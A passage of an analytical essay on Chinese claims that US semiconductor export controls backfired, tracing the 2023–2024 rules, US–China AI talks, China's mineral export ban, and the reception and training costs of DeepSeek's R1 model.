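On 7 October 2023, exactly a year after the first China-wide chip rules, *China Daily* went from saying that the controls had failed to saying that they helped Chinese firms. *More US steps on chips seen as harmful* (Ma, 2023) collected Chinese experts' reactions to Raimondo's Senate testimony on 4 October, under a subheading that called the curbs "not only failing but also boosting Chinese firms". A month before, an editorial in the newspaper had said it might be too early to draw conclusions from the Mate 60 Pro.

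None of the experts went quite as far as the subheading. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said the curbs would fail in the long term and "could even backfire", because Huawei's success would lead Chinese companies to put more into research. Li Xianjun, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said China still needed long-term research spending to become self-reliant in key chip technologies. Xiang was making a prediction, and the article has no figures on research budgets, orders or output to show that companies had started investing more.

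The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a gloomier account that month. According to Watching America's *China Ministry of State Security* (2023), the ministry called the phone an important breakthrough and quoted American newspapers' doubts about the controls, but warned that the outlook for technology security remained grim. The ministry had its own reason not to declare victory, since its job is to keep Chinese people alert to foreign threats.

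### The October 2023 rules and Raimondo's reply

Ten days after the *China Daily* article, the US government announced tighter rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The rules were not a response to the phone or the boasting. American officials had already briefed Beijing on them, and Chinese officials had long known an update was coming, according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*.

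The main loophole in the 2022 rules was that they restricted an AI chip only if both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips exceeded set limits. Nvidia slowed the links without reducing the computing speed and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports BIS's view that such chips let Chinese companies train models almost as well as they could with the best hardware.

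The 2023 rules dropped the test on links between chips. They scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the new limit of 4,800. The H800 scores nearly 16,000. A second limit covered the score per square millimetre of silicon, so that a company could not replace one large chip with several small, dense ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, and for the next year and a half Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

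BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and put two Chinese designers of AI chips, Moore Threads and Biren, on the Entity List. The listing also covered foreign-made goods that use American technology, so the two companies could no longer rely on foundries abroad. Two days later, the *China Daily* editorial *Washington gives in to its dark side* (2023) criticised the listings. An industry analyst, Ma Jihua, told Global Times, in *Intensifying US limits on AI chip exports to China*, that the rules might bring self-reliance in AI chips "sooner than expected". He also expected Chinese AI firms to feel less secure and to rush to buy chips in the short term. In his forecast, the controls hurt companies that use chips and help those that make them, a distinction that the *China Daily* subheading did not make.

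Raimondo answered the celebrations on 21 April 2024, in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. She said Huawei's chip was "years behind what we have in the United States" and presented the gap as a success for the controls (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). She was right about the gap, which TechInsights had put at two to two and a half generations. But Chinese factories had been years behind before the controls began, so the gap alone does not show that the controls caused it. Raimondo judged the policy by the American lead, while Chinese commentators judged it by whether China could make the chip at all. Meanwhile, her department was pressing Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Germany to restrict more, which suggests she did not think the existing controls were enough.

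In mid-2024 Huawei appeared to have better evidence. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Has Biden's China chip war backfired?*, it was preparing an AI processor, the Ascend 910C, which it said rivalled Nvidia's H100. If so, the 910C would easily beat the H20. But according to CSIS, Huawei builds each 910C from two chiplets, so the two million chiplets it had tricked TSMC into making were enough for up to a million processors.

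Chinese toolmakers are better evidence for the backfire claim. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argued that before October 2022 Chinese chip factories could buy the best American, Japanese and Dutch machines, so they had little reason to help domestic suppliers improve. Afterwards hundreds of Chinese companies began to coordinate, with Huawei organising much of the work. "In some sense, of course, the controls have been successful," Triolo said, but they had also "massively incentivized" Chinese industry to get round them, and American toolmakers were the biggest losers.

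### Woodside, November 2023

*All In* (2023), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, described the October rules as a bet that Washington could tighten controls on an economically insecure China and still manage the relationship through diplomacy. Four weeks after the rules, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. This was the first step towards a deal to reduce the risk of AI accidents, misuse or military escalation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement to hold talks a "modest deliverable".

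The two governments described the AI talks differently. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through the talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), listed the talks among several areas of "dialogue and cooperation" and did not mention risk or safety. Elsewhere in the Chinese text, Xi names AI as a field of common interest, like climate change.

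According to the Chinese readout, Xi also complained that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and asked the United States to lift its unilateral sanctions. In the same passage he said that outside forces would not stop China's growth. The American readout omits this complaint, and the Chinese one omits Biden's reply that he would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against American security.

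### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held only one round of AI talks in this period, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Beforehand, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks without aiming for particular results, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). American negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion again in September 2026, when they proposed an AI incident alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

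The Chinese delegation raised the restrictions anyway. According to the foreign ministry's Chinese text, published by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, China stated its 严正立场 (solemn position) on American 限制打压 (restriction and suppression) of China in AI. The official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), translates the second phrase as "restrictions and repression". A "solemn position" is milder than "solemn representations" (严正交涉), the usual Chinese term for a formal diplomatic protest. The text does not mention chips, but chip controls were by far the most important restriction then in force. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS in Singapore, reads the sentence as a clear reference to export controls. Washington was also considering limits on exports of AI models and on cloud computing, so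 the complaint probably covered those too.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reports that the United States raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but it omits the Chinese complaint. The Chinese account does not mention the American concerns. Both governments called the meeting constructive.

China does not seem to have come prepared to bargain over chips, judging by the lists of delegates. Beijing sent its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator, and diplomats from the government and the party. It did not send the commerce ministry, which handles countermeasures to export controls, although the US Commerce Department was there. Neither government listed a defence official, which limited what the two sides could settle about military AI.

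Zhu Rongsheng, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, that a regular channel for AI talks would let each side explain its security concerns and so reduce "strategic misjudgments". He also hoped that the two countries would write rules together. *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (Global Times, 2024) said that the talks could help prevent conflict and that both powers had a duty to lead the world in regulating AI. The article called it an "unrealistic fantasy" for Washington to suppress China while expecting it to follow the American lead in a dialogue.

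These commentators rarely claimed that the controls had backfired. The *Global Times* said that the United States wanted to stop China from "catching up", which implies that China was behind. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) that American hardliners would not change their attitude but that China still hoped to cooperate. Zhu came closest to the backfire claim, arguing that American AI companies would lose Chinese users and partners. When discussing AI safety, Chinese commentators presented their country as the injured party, which is a better argument for lifting the controls than a claim to have overcome them.

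### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) describe this agreement in almost the same words. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) added "instead of AI". A fuller Chinese account published a few hours later, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), added commitments to deal with AI risks, make AI safer and develop military AI prudently, all of which the White House had also listed. The Chinese text from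 Woodside had not mentioned AI risk at all.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan said that the two countries had never made this statement before. The United States had made its own commitment in 2022 and, in May 2024, had urged China to match it. A reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to sign an international text with a similar rule from a meeting in Seoul. Sullivan would not guess why Beijing had changed its position.

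The commitment was small. Sullivan saw no imminent danger that either country would hand its nuclear weapons to AI, so neither had to give up a plan it was known to have. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both militaries can still use AI to detect a missile launch, choose targets or advise the person who decides. It includes no means of verification, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would honour it.

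Xi did not make it depend on chips, though he raised them at the same meeting. In his opening remarks he criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). According to the Chinese readout, he also called containment "bound to fail" and named China's right to development as one of four red lines. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, an Australian commentary, treated his remarks on the controls as standard talking points. Sullivan described them in much the same way and added that Biden had defended the policy again.

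### New controls and the gallium ban, December 2024

On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company made nearly all of it, so a Chinese firm that could make its own processors might still lack the memory they needed. The department also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking machine and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. Triolo had predicted a "Huawei revenge rule" that summer and blamed it partly on Raimondo's anger about the phone. The focus on memory and machines fits a simpler explanation, that officials were trying to block the options Chinese chipmakers still had.

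China's commerce ministry replied the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and in the radio chips of phones, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium and around 60% of its refined germanium. The ministry also forbade companies in other countries to pass Chinese supplies on to American buyers. The United States had been applying its chip rules to foreign companies in this way since 2020, a practice Beijing had often condemned.

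In 2023 China had taken the milder step of requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. CSIS called this mostly a "warning shot" because Beijing meant to approve most applications. CSIS also thought that China's weak economy would discourage harsher steps that might frighten off investors. That restraint had weakened by the end of 2024, when China banned exports of both metals to the United States. The ban had little immediate effect, since Chinese customs data showed no direct shipments of raw gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of the year. It mattered more as a precedent for the rare-earth controls of 2025.

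### Confidence or bluff

At Woodside, Xi said in the same paragraph that outside forces would not stop China and that the United States should lift its sanctions. A leader who expected China to recover eventually could say both, because he would still want to avoid the difficult years before then. China also lost nothing by complaining, and doing so put the American restrictions on record for countries it hoped to win over.

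The backfire claim is harder to reconcile with the complaint, because China would have little reason to object to controls that helped it. The explanation is probably that the controls help some Chinese companies and hurt others. A ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei and SMIC customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, while Chinese AI developers have to make do with fewer or worse chips. A diplomat in Geneva could therefore complain about real harm to the developers while a newspaper at home celebrated real gains for the chipmakers.

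A government that was bluffing would have made the same boasts in public and had its diplomats ask for relief in closed meetings, where boasting was of little use. These statements are therefore not conclusive evidence of what China's leaders believed.

The ban is slightly better evidence, because a government that thought the controls harmless would have had little reason to risk its own trade by answering them. It suggests that Beijing minded the December rules, though it does not show that Beijing expected to lose, since a confident government might also retaliate to discourage further controls.

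The talks are weak evidence too. China went to Geneva and accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons without getting any relief from the chip controls, so neither its claims of victory nor its grievance kept it from discussing AI risk. But neither step required much of China. Responsible Statecraft argues that the chip policy made serious dialogue on AI harder, and Zhu said the same of American containment in general. That effect would be strongest for a deal limiting what AI developers could build. If Chinese leaders believed Washington wanted to keep them in second place, they could easily see such a limit as another export control.

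## How DeepSeek's R1 became a second proof, January to March 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after Washington's December rules. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said it had spent under $6 million training the model underneath R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023. That figure covers only the final training run.

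For most of a week, few people outside the industry noticed R1. Posts on X comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT rose slightly after the release and steeply from Friday 24 January, according to the New York social media analysis company Graphika, cited in a Reuters story in Business Recorder. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. Hetzner (2025) reported that morning, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, that Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Investors began to doubt that American companies needed to spend so much on AI. Nvidia lost 18% of its market value that day, or $589 billion (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*), the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on Wall Street.

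Most people in China had never heard of DeepSeek until that weekend, according to *DeepSeek*, by the BBC's Wang and da Silva. Within days, social media users were praising its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as one of "three AI heroes" from Guangdong province. Another of the three, Kaiming He, teaches at MIT.

Chinese state media could therefore cite foreign praise. In *人气超ChatGPT的“东方力量”,DeepSeek强在哪?*, a 29 January report for the state-run China News Service, Wei (2025) wrote that Trump and OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged the shock, and that the New York Times considered matching ChatGPT a milestone in itself. Wei also asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list its strengths and printed the answer, which included video analysis and speech recognition, although R1 works only with text.

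### Bloggers and state media

The most enthusiastic early commentary was about national pride and had little to do with export controls. Feng Ji, the producer of the hit video game Black Myth: Wukong, wrote on Weibo that DeepSeek "may be a technology achievement that can change a nation's fortune" (translated in Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs*, 28 January). He was happy that the breakthrough had come from a purely Chinese company. People Reuters interviewed on the street in Beijing on 28 January also expressed national pride. One, a 24-year-old student, was pleased that a Chinese company could match Meta and OpenAI.

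Another user wrote on Weibo on 28 January that the fall in American shares showed the ban on Nvidia's advanced chips had "failed completely", and that the Americans had hurt themselves more than their enemy. The next day Chen Xi, a commentator on military affairs, wrote on his WeChat account that American containment and sanctions in advanced technology had "completely failed". Foreign readers saw his remark in a Reuters report by Baptista and Diviggiano, which sites such as Nukta republished. Chen was giving his own opinion, and what Reuters quoted contains no argument about chips or models.

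The Weibo user's point about self-harm is weaker than it looks. Nvidia's shares fell because investors feared that AI developers everywhere would need fewer chips, not because of lost sales in China. By early March the price had mostly recovered, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025).

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times with a large following, was more precise. He wrote that DeepSeek had shaken "the myth of America's invincibility in high tech" and called into question the American habit of spending unparalleled amounts of money to develop technology. He was criticizing Silicon Valley's business model more than the Commerce Department. Hu also shared a viral answer in which DeepSeek's chatbot gave six reasons for Nvidia's fall and concluded that it had "nothing to do with DeepSeek".

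Global Times was restrained at first. On 29 January it reported industry observers' view that China and the United States had significant room to cooperate on governing AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*, a South Korean article that remarked on the modest tone. A week later the paper declared vindication in an editorial, *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025).

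By then NASA had blocked DeepSeek on its systems, the US Navy had told its members not to use it, and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to ban American investment in Chinese AI. The editorial complained of American hostility and warned against using tariffs, export controls or intellectual property claims to block the company. It used the vindication story mainly to argue against new restrictions. A later Global Times opinion article, *What US should grasp from DeepSeek’s technological leap*, came closer to the backfire claim by presenting DeepSeek's success as the "effect" of Washington's blockade, with ironic quotation marks around the word.

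Other state outlets tended to leave the claim to others. An opinion piece in China Daily credited "some Western outlets" with saying that DeepSeek had shattered Western illusions of containing China, and in its own words called the company's success only a "morale booster" for a public weary of the restrictions. In People's Daily Overseas Edition, Yao (2025), an associate professor at Fudan University, argued in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* that DeepSeek's strong results with limited computing power broke "the logic of computing power monopoly". On 21 February, Xinhua (2025) quoted praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman and wrote of the strength of Chinese firms. The same day, China Daily ran a press column headlined *DeepSeek a breakthrough but bottlenecks remain* (2025). Xin's commentary *DeepSeek and Chinese model* (2025) went furthest, announcing the "demise of high fences" in its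 title, but it carried a note that the views were not necessarily those of Xinhua.

### The view from Zhejiang's propaganda office

The most careful official treatment of R1 came from DeepSeek's home province, Zhejiang. The market crash fell in the same week as Lunar New Year, and on 30 January Análisis Urbano (2025), a Colombian news site, noted from Shanghai that few official bodies had commented on the company. The exception was the publicity department of the Communist Party's Zhejiang committee, whose staff worked on a commentary on 28 January while most of the country was on holiday. Reuters attributed the commentary to the provincial government's media office, but the account that published it, Zhejiang Publicity, belongs to the party. The account has a reputation for shaping opinion well beyond the province. In late November 2022, days before China abandoned its strict Covid rules,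 it published a widely shared article arguing that people should come before epidemic control.

In a commentary reproduced in full in Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025), provincial officials attributed to "many American experts" the view that the US chip policy was absurd, then wrote that reality had proved American containment "cannot halt China's technological progress". They also wrote that Chinese companies facing "waves of chip bans" had taken other paths, which is a mild form of the claim that the controls backfired.

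Much of the commentary, however, is a warning to Chinese readers. The officials wrote that public discussion swings between claims that China is "light-years ahead" and despair that it is decades behind, and that neither is rational. They added that no country leads in everything and that people should not treat China's leading industries as permanently dominant. Reuters quoted them as saying, "We need to leave the narrow prism of triumphalism." Pekingnology translates what appears to be the same line as a call to transcend "a narrow, competitive mindset", which is closer to an argument for sharing technology than to a rebuke, but the rest of the text supports Reuters' reading. More than 100,000 people had read the commentary by the time Reuters reported it.

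A party office has practical reasons for such a warning. If officials encourage people to believe that China has already won, they will have to explain the next setback. Boasting had preceded the tougher American rules of 2023, even if it did not cause them. The officials may also have believed the warning, since Zhejiang was short of chips too.

### A different kind of proof from the phone

Reuters and Bloomberg both compared the mood with the celebrations of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. The similarity of tone hides several differences.

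In 2023 Chinese internet users and *Global Times* declared victory days before foreign engineers had opened the phone, and Huawei would not discuss the processor. In 2025 foreigners made the large claims first, and an American investor's alarm persuades a sceptical Chinese reader more than a *Global Times* editorial does. Foreigners could also check the claims, because DeepSeek had published its model and methods. Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results, according to CSIS, which rejected the suggestion that DeepSeek had faked them for propaganda.

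American academics also claimed that the controls had backfired. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told AFP that limited access to chips had "forced the DeepSeek team to train more efficient models", in an article the Bangkok Post ran as *DeepSeek’s ‘Sputnik moment’ exposes holes in US chip curbs*. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, whom Chinese commentators had much less reason to repeat, countered in the same article that the cost of the underlying model fitted a long trend of AI becoming cheaper to train.

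The companies also differed. Huawei was a national champion that had been under American sanctions since 2019. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had made its money from automated share trading, including high-frequency trading, which China had banned for a time. Liang had given only two interviews to Chinese media before January 2025. Officials could hardly present DeepSeek as the product of a state programme, and most praised Chinese talent and openness instead.

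Unlike the Mate 60, which was evidence of what Chinese factories could make, R1 was evidence of what Chinese engineers could do with chips that Nvidia had designed and TSMC had made in Taiwan. It was therefore relevant to the claim that the controls had not kept China from building good AI models, but had little bearing on the claim that China no longer needed foreign chips. Commentators such as Chen Xi, who wrote of "advanced technology" in general, did not distinguish between the two claims.

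### Accounts that spread the story abroad

On 30 January, Graphika gave Reuters a report on how Chinese state-linked accounts had promoted DeepSeek. It covered posts by diplomats, embassies and state media on X, Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese platforms Weibo and Toutiao. Days before American shares fell, these accounts were sharing media coverage of the launch and promoting the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance in AI.

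The analysts also found a video on a YouTube channel that behaved like those in Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had identified in 2023. The video was the only sign of covert activity in the Reuters account. The rest was embassies and newspapers openly promoting a Chinese company, which is part of their normal work.

In its public statement, which summarizes the press coverage, Graphika concludes that China can "quickly mobilize a range of actors" to spread such stories. Neither the statement nor the Reuters article gives the number of accounts or posts, or how many people saw them. Graphika sells its monitoring to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check how its analysts decided that an account was state-linked. The rise in discussion they measured on X covered all users, and it became steep four days after the release,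 when American investors and engineers were arguing about R1. The findings show that official accounts joined in early, but not that they caused the excitement, which the app's popularity and the alarm of people like Andreessen are enough to explain.

Chinese state-affiliated accounts ignored OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had improperly used its data, but *Global Times* suggested American involvement in cyberattacks on DeepSeek, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that tracks such accounts. A later *Global Times* report listed sources of the attacks in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself.

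### What officials said

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was the first senior diplomat to use DeepSeek as an argument against the controls. At a press conference in New York on 3 February, he said that technological containment and restriction "do not work" and that the United States in particular should learn this lesson (UN, 2025). *From Huawei, Tiktok, to Deepseek* (Global Times, 2025) reports that he also asked how many more bans Washington wanted to impose and said that the two leading AI nations must cooperate.

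The foreign ministry in Beijing was more restrained. On 6 February, when asked about South Korean ministries blocking DeepSeek, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, objected to "overstretched" ideas of national security and promised to protect Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson* (2025). Four days later a *China Daily* reporter gave him a chance to praise DeepSeek by asking about its performance and low costs. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025* (2025), Guo referred the question to the "competent authorities" and said that China took the safety and security of AI seriously and opposed politicising technology. He did not mention chips. Spokespeople often deflect questions about individual companies, so this answer is only modest evidence of a decision to play R1 down.

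On 4 March Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the annual session of China's parliament, said DeepSeek had contributed "Chinese wisdom" to the world through open sharing, according to Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity* (2025). Three days later Wang Yi was much less restrained. As foreign minister and a member of the Politburo, he carried far more weight than any official who had previously spoken about R1. Asked about DeepSeek, he said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough" and that "where there is suppression, there is innovation". He placed the company in a line of Chinese achievements that began with the atomic bomb, according to the transcript in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025).

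Wang's sentence is the backfire claim in its general form, that American pressure caused Chinese success. Officials were therefore more careful than commentators in January and February, but by March they differed mostly in wording. Wang admitted that the journey had "not been smooth" and complained of unjustified suppression in chipmaking, whereas Chen Xi had written as if the contest were over.

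Officials also tended to offer cooperation. Fu Cong spoke of bridging the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and Wang of sharing Chinese technology with developing ones. Neither proposed anything to reduce the risk of AI accidents or military misuse. Chinese speakers at the Geneva talks had mostly presented their country as the injured party, but after R1 a diplomat could also present it as an equal whose consent any AI rules would need.

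Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who writes on AI and security at Tsinghua University, made the older complaint in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She argued that China and the United States could keep AI under control if they worked together, but that American efforts to block Chinese technology were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". On her account, the controls hindered safety work whether or not they were slowing China down.

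### Liang's meetings with the leaders

On the day of the release Liang attended a meeting in Beijing with China's premier, Li Qiang, who hears opinions each January on the draft of the government's annual report. According to Geopolitechs, the guests included bankers, the party secretary of Zhejiang University, a robotics expert and a champion gymnast, and Liang was the only one from a company building large language models. He was one of nine people asked to speak, according to a Reuters profile in Business Recorder.

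The organisers must have invited Liang before the public had seen R1, so some officials already thought well of DeepSeek when most Western investors had never heard of it. But the meeting was not a celebration of the model. Xinhua's official account, *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), does not name Liang or his company, and reports Li warning of growing "uncertainty and instability in the external environment". A week later, on 27 January, the state broadcaster's English service published a profile of Liang, *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), illustrated with pictures of him speaking at the meeting.

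Gregory Allen of CSIS told the BBC that DeepSeek had deliberately released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, and that the timing and message were what the Chinese government wanted. The case for deliberate timing is weaker than it was for the Mate 60 Pro. The meeting with Li and the coming holiday explain the date about as well, and a company that wanted to embarrass a new president would probably have drawn more attention to its release.

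Liang was among the dozens of private entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping on 17 February. CGTN (2025) reported that state broadcaster footage showed him in the audience, and the broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian account confirmed his attendance, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*. He did not speak. The six who did included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and the founders of a chip company and of Unitree, a robot maker from Hangzhou.

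The official readout of the meeting, which the newsletter Sinocism (2025) published in Chinese and English, does not mention DeepSeek or American controls. Xi promised private companies equal treatment, easier finance and protection from arbitrary fines, and called their difficulties temporary and surmountable. The meeting was an obvious occasion for the leadership to present R1 as proof that the controls had failed, but it did not do so. Xi wanted to restore confidence that his own government had damaged with its crackdown on technology companies from 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts called the meeting a symbolic end to that crackdown, though in practice it had ended years earlier.

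Ren's remarks at the meeting are better evidence about the controls. According to CSIS, he told Xi that recent breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had eased his worries about the shortage of advanced Chinese chips and the damage from the controls. He also said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, whose government supports Huawei. Even so, he was describing a goal three years away, and his optimism rested on Huawei's own manufacturing.

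### Confidence among investors and firms

Investors grew more confident. In January, shares of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong began what China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* (2025) called a historic rally. By mid-February Alibaba's shares were at their highest since 2022, according to another Fortune (2025) article. Some of this had causes other than R1. Apple was putting Alibaba's AI into iPhones sold in China, and there were rumours of a meeting between Alibaba and the authorities. CSIS still found in March that investors' interest in Chinese technology companies had grown significantly and remained high.

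A rising share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the controls. Someone who expected cheap AI models to raise Alibaba's profits would buy its shares whether or not Huawei could replace Nvidia. A Reuters report on VOA's site, published around the time of Xi's meeting, covered the talk of repricing Chinese assets but also noted that the chip controls were still hampering China's efforts.

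Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu responded by releasing advanced models in the following weeks, many of them free to download, according to Nover's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions*. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Nover that DeepSeek had raised confidence in China's ability to innovate and persuaded policymakers to push harder. She pointed to a new national venture capital fund, more state-backed lending for technology and plans to let unprofitable firms sell shares. Beijing had been promoting self-reliance long before R1, so the model may have affected the timing of these measures more than their direction.

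Thibaut also said that Chinese firms had strong reasons to buy domestic chips, even ones worse than Nvidia's, because they could not predict which foreign chips they would be able to get. That is a sign of worry about the controls, and that worry could grow alongside pride in DeepSeek. Liang had expressed the same worry in his interviews before R1, when he called the American ban on advanced chips his company's main challenge.

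## What DeepSeek showed about the controls

Liang's complaint about chips seems at odds with DeepSeek's fame for reportedly training a leading model for under $6 million, which led many people to conclude that expensive chips no longer mattered much. In China, *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* (Wu, 2025) credited DeepSeek's low-cost training with breaking the "monopoly and blockade" of high-end computing power. DeepSeek's engineers made a more modest claim and published enough about their hardware and methods for outsiders to test it.

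### The $5.6 million

R1 is a version of V3, a general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, with further training in reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training V3 by multiplying the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips. Running 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model took 2,664,000 chip-hours, training it to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days for the whole cluster, which comes to $5.576 million. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the extra training that produced R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent.

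The engineers wrote that this total excluded their earlier research and trial runs of different designs. It also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy relying on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers holding about 60,000 Nvidia chips. That averages $27,000 a chip, so the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $55 million to buy, ten times the total the engineers reported.

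DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on the output of American models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI accused it of this, and CSIS thinks the evidence is quite strong, because early versions of DeepSeek's models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when asked what they were. But a model could also pick up that answer from the many ChatGPT conversations on the open web, so it doesn't prove distillation.

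DeepSeek was open about what it had left out, and CSIS does not accuse it of deception. Some journalists were less careful. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) compared V3's $5.576 million with $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and called both the cost of training. But the same profile repeated an awkward question for Liang that DeepSeek's own chatbot had written at a news outlet's request: did the cost advantage come from cheap computing power that High-Flyer had hoarded early on? The magazine thought this question nearly summed up the controversy.

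### How the H800 stayed legal

Nvidia got the A800 and H800 past the October 2022 rules by slowing their links to other chips. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a new chip for China, and Chinese companies to buy the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, instead. The officials did not know that Nvidia puts fuses in its chips so it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on the A100 to make the A800.

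The H800 took a little more redesign, but it had essentially the same computing power as the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. The main difference, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is that the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, though this includes chips for other uses. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the ban, since buyers had a legal chip that was nearly as good. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first China-wide rules. The only other Chinese companies with that many were four large technology firms. DeepSeek used A100s for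 the small-scale experiments that preceded R1.

DeepSeek may also have had banned chips. By SemiAnalysis's count it had at least 10,000 H100s, which it would have good reason to hide because selling them in China has never been legal. The best evidence that it trained V3 on H800s is that its engineers worked hard to get around slow links between chips, which they would not have needed to do with H100s.

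### Four ways to save computing power

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all of them on every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. In most of its layers, the engineers divided the parameters into 256 groups, called experts, and a small calculation selects the eight best suited to each token. The model also uses one additional expert on every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

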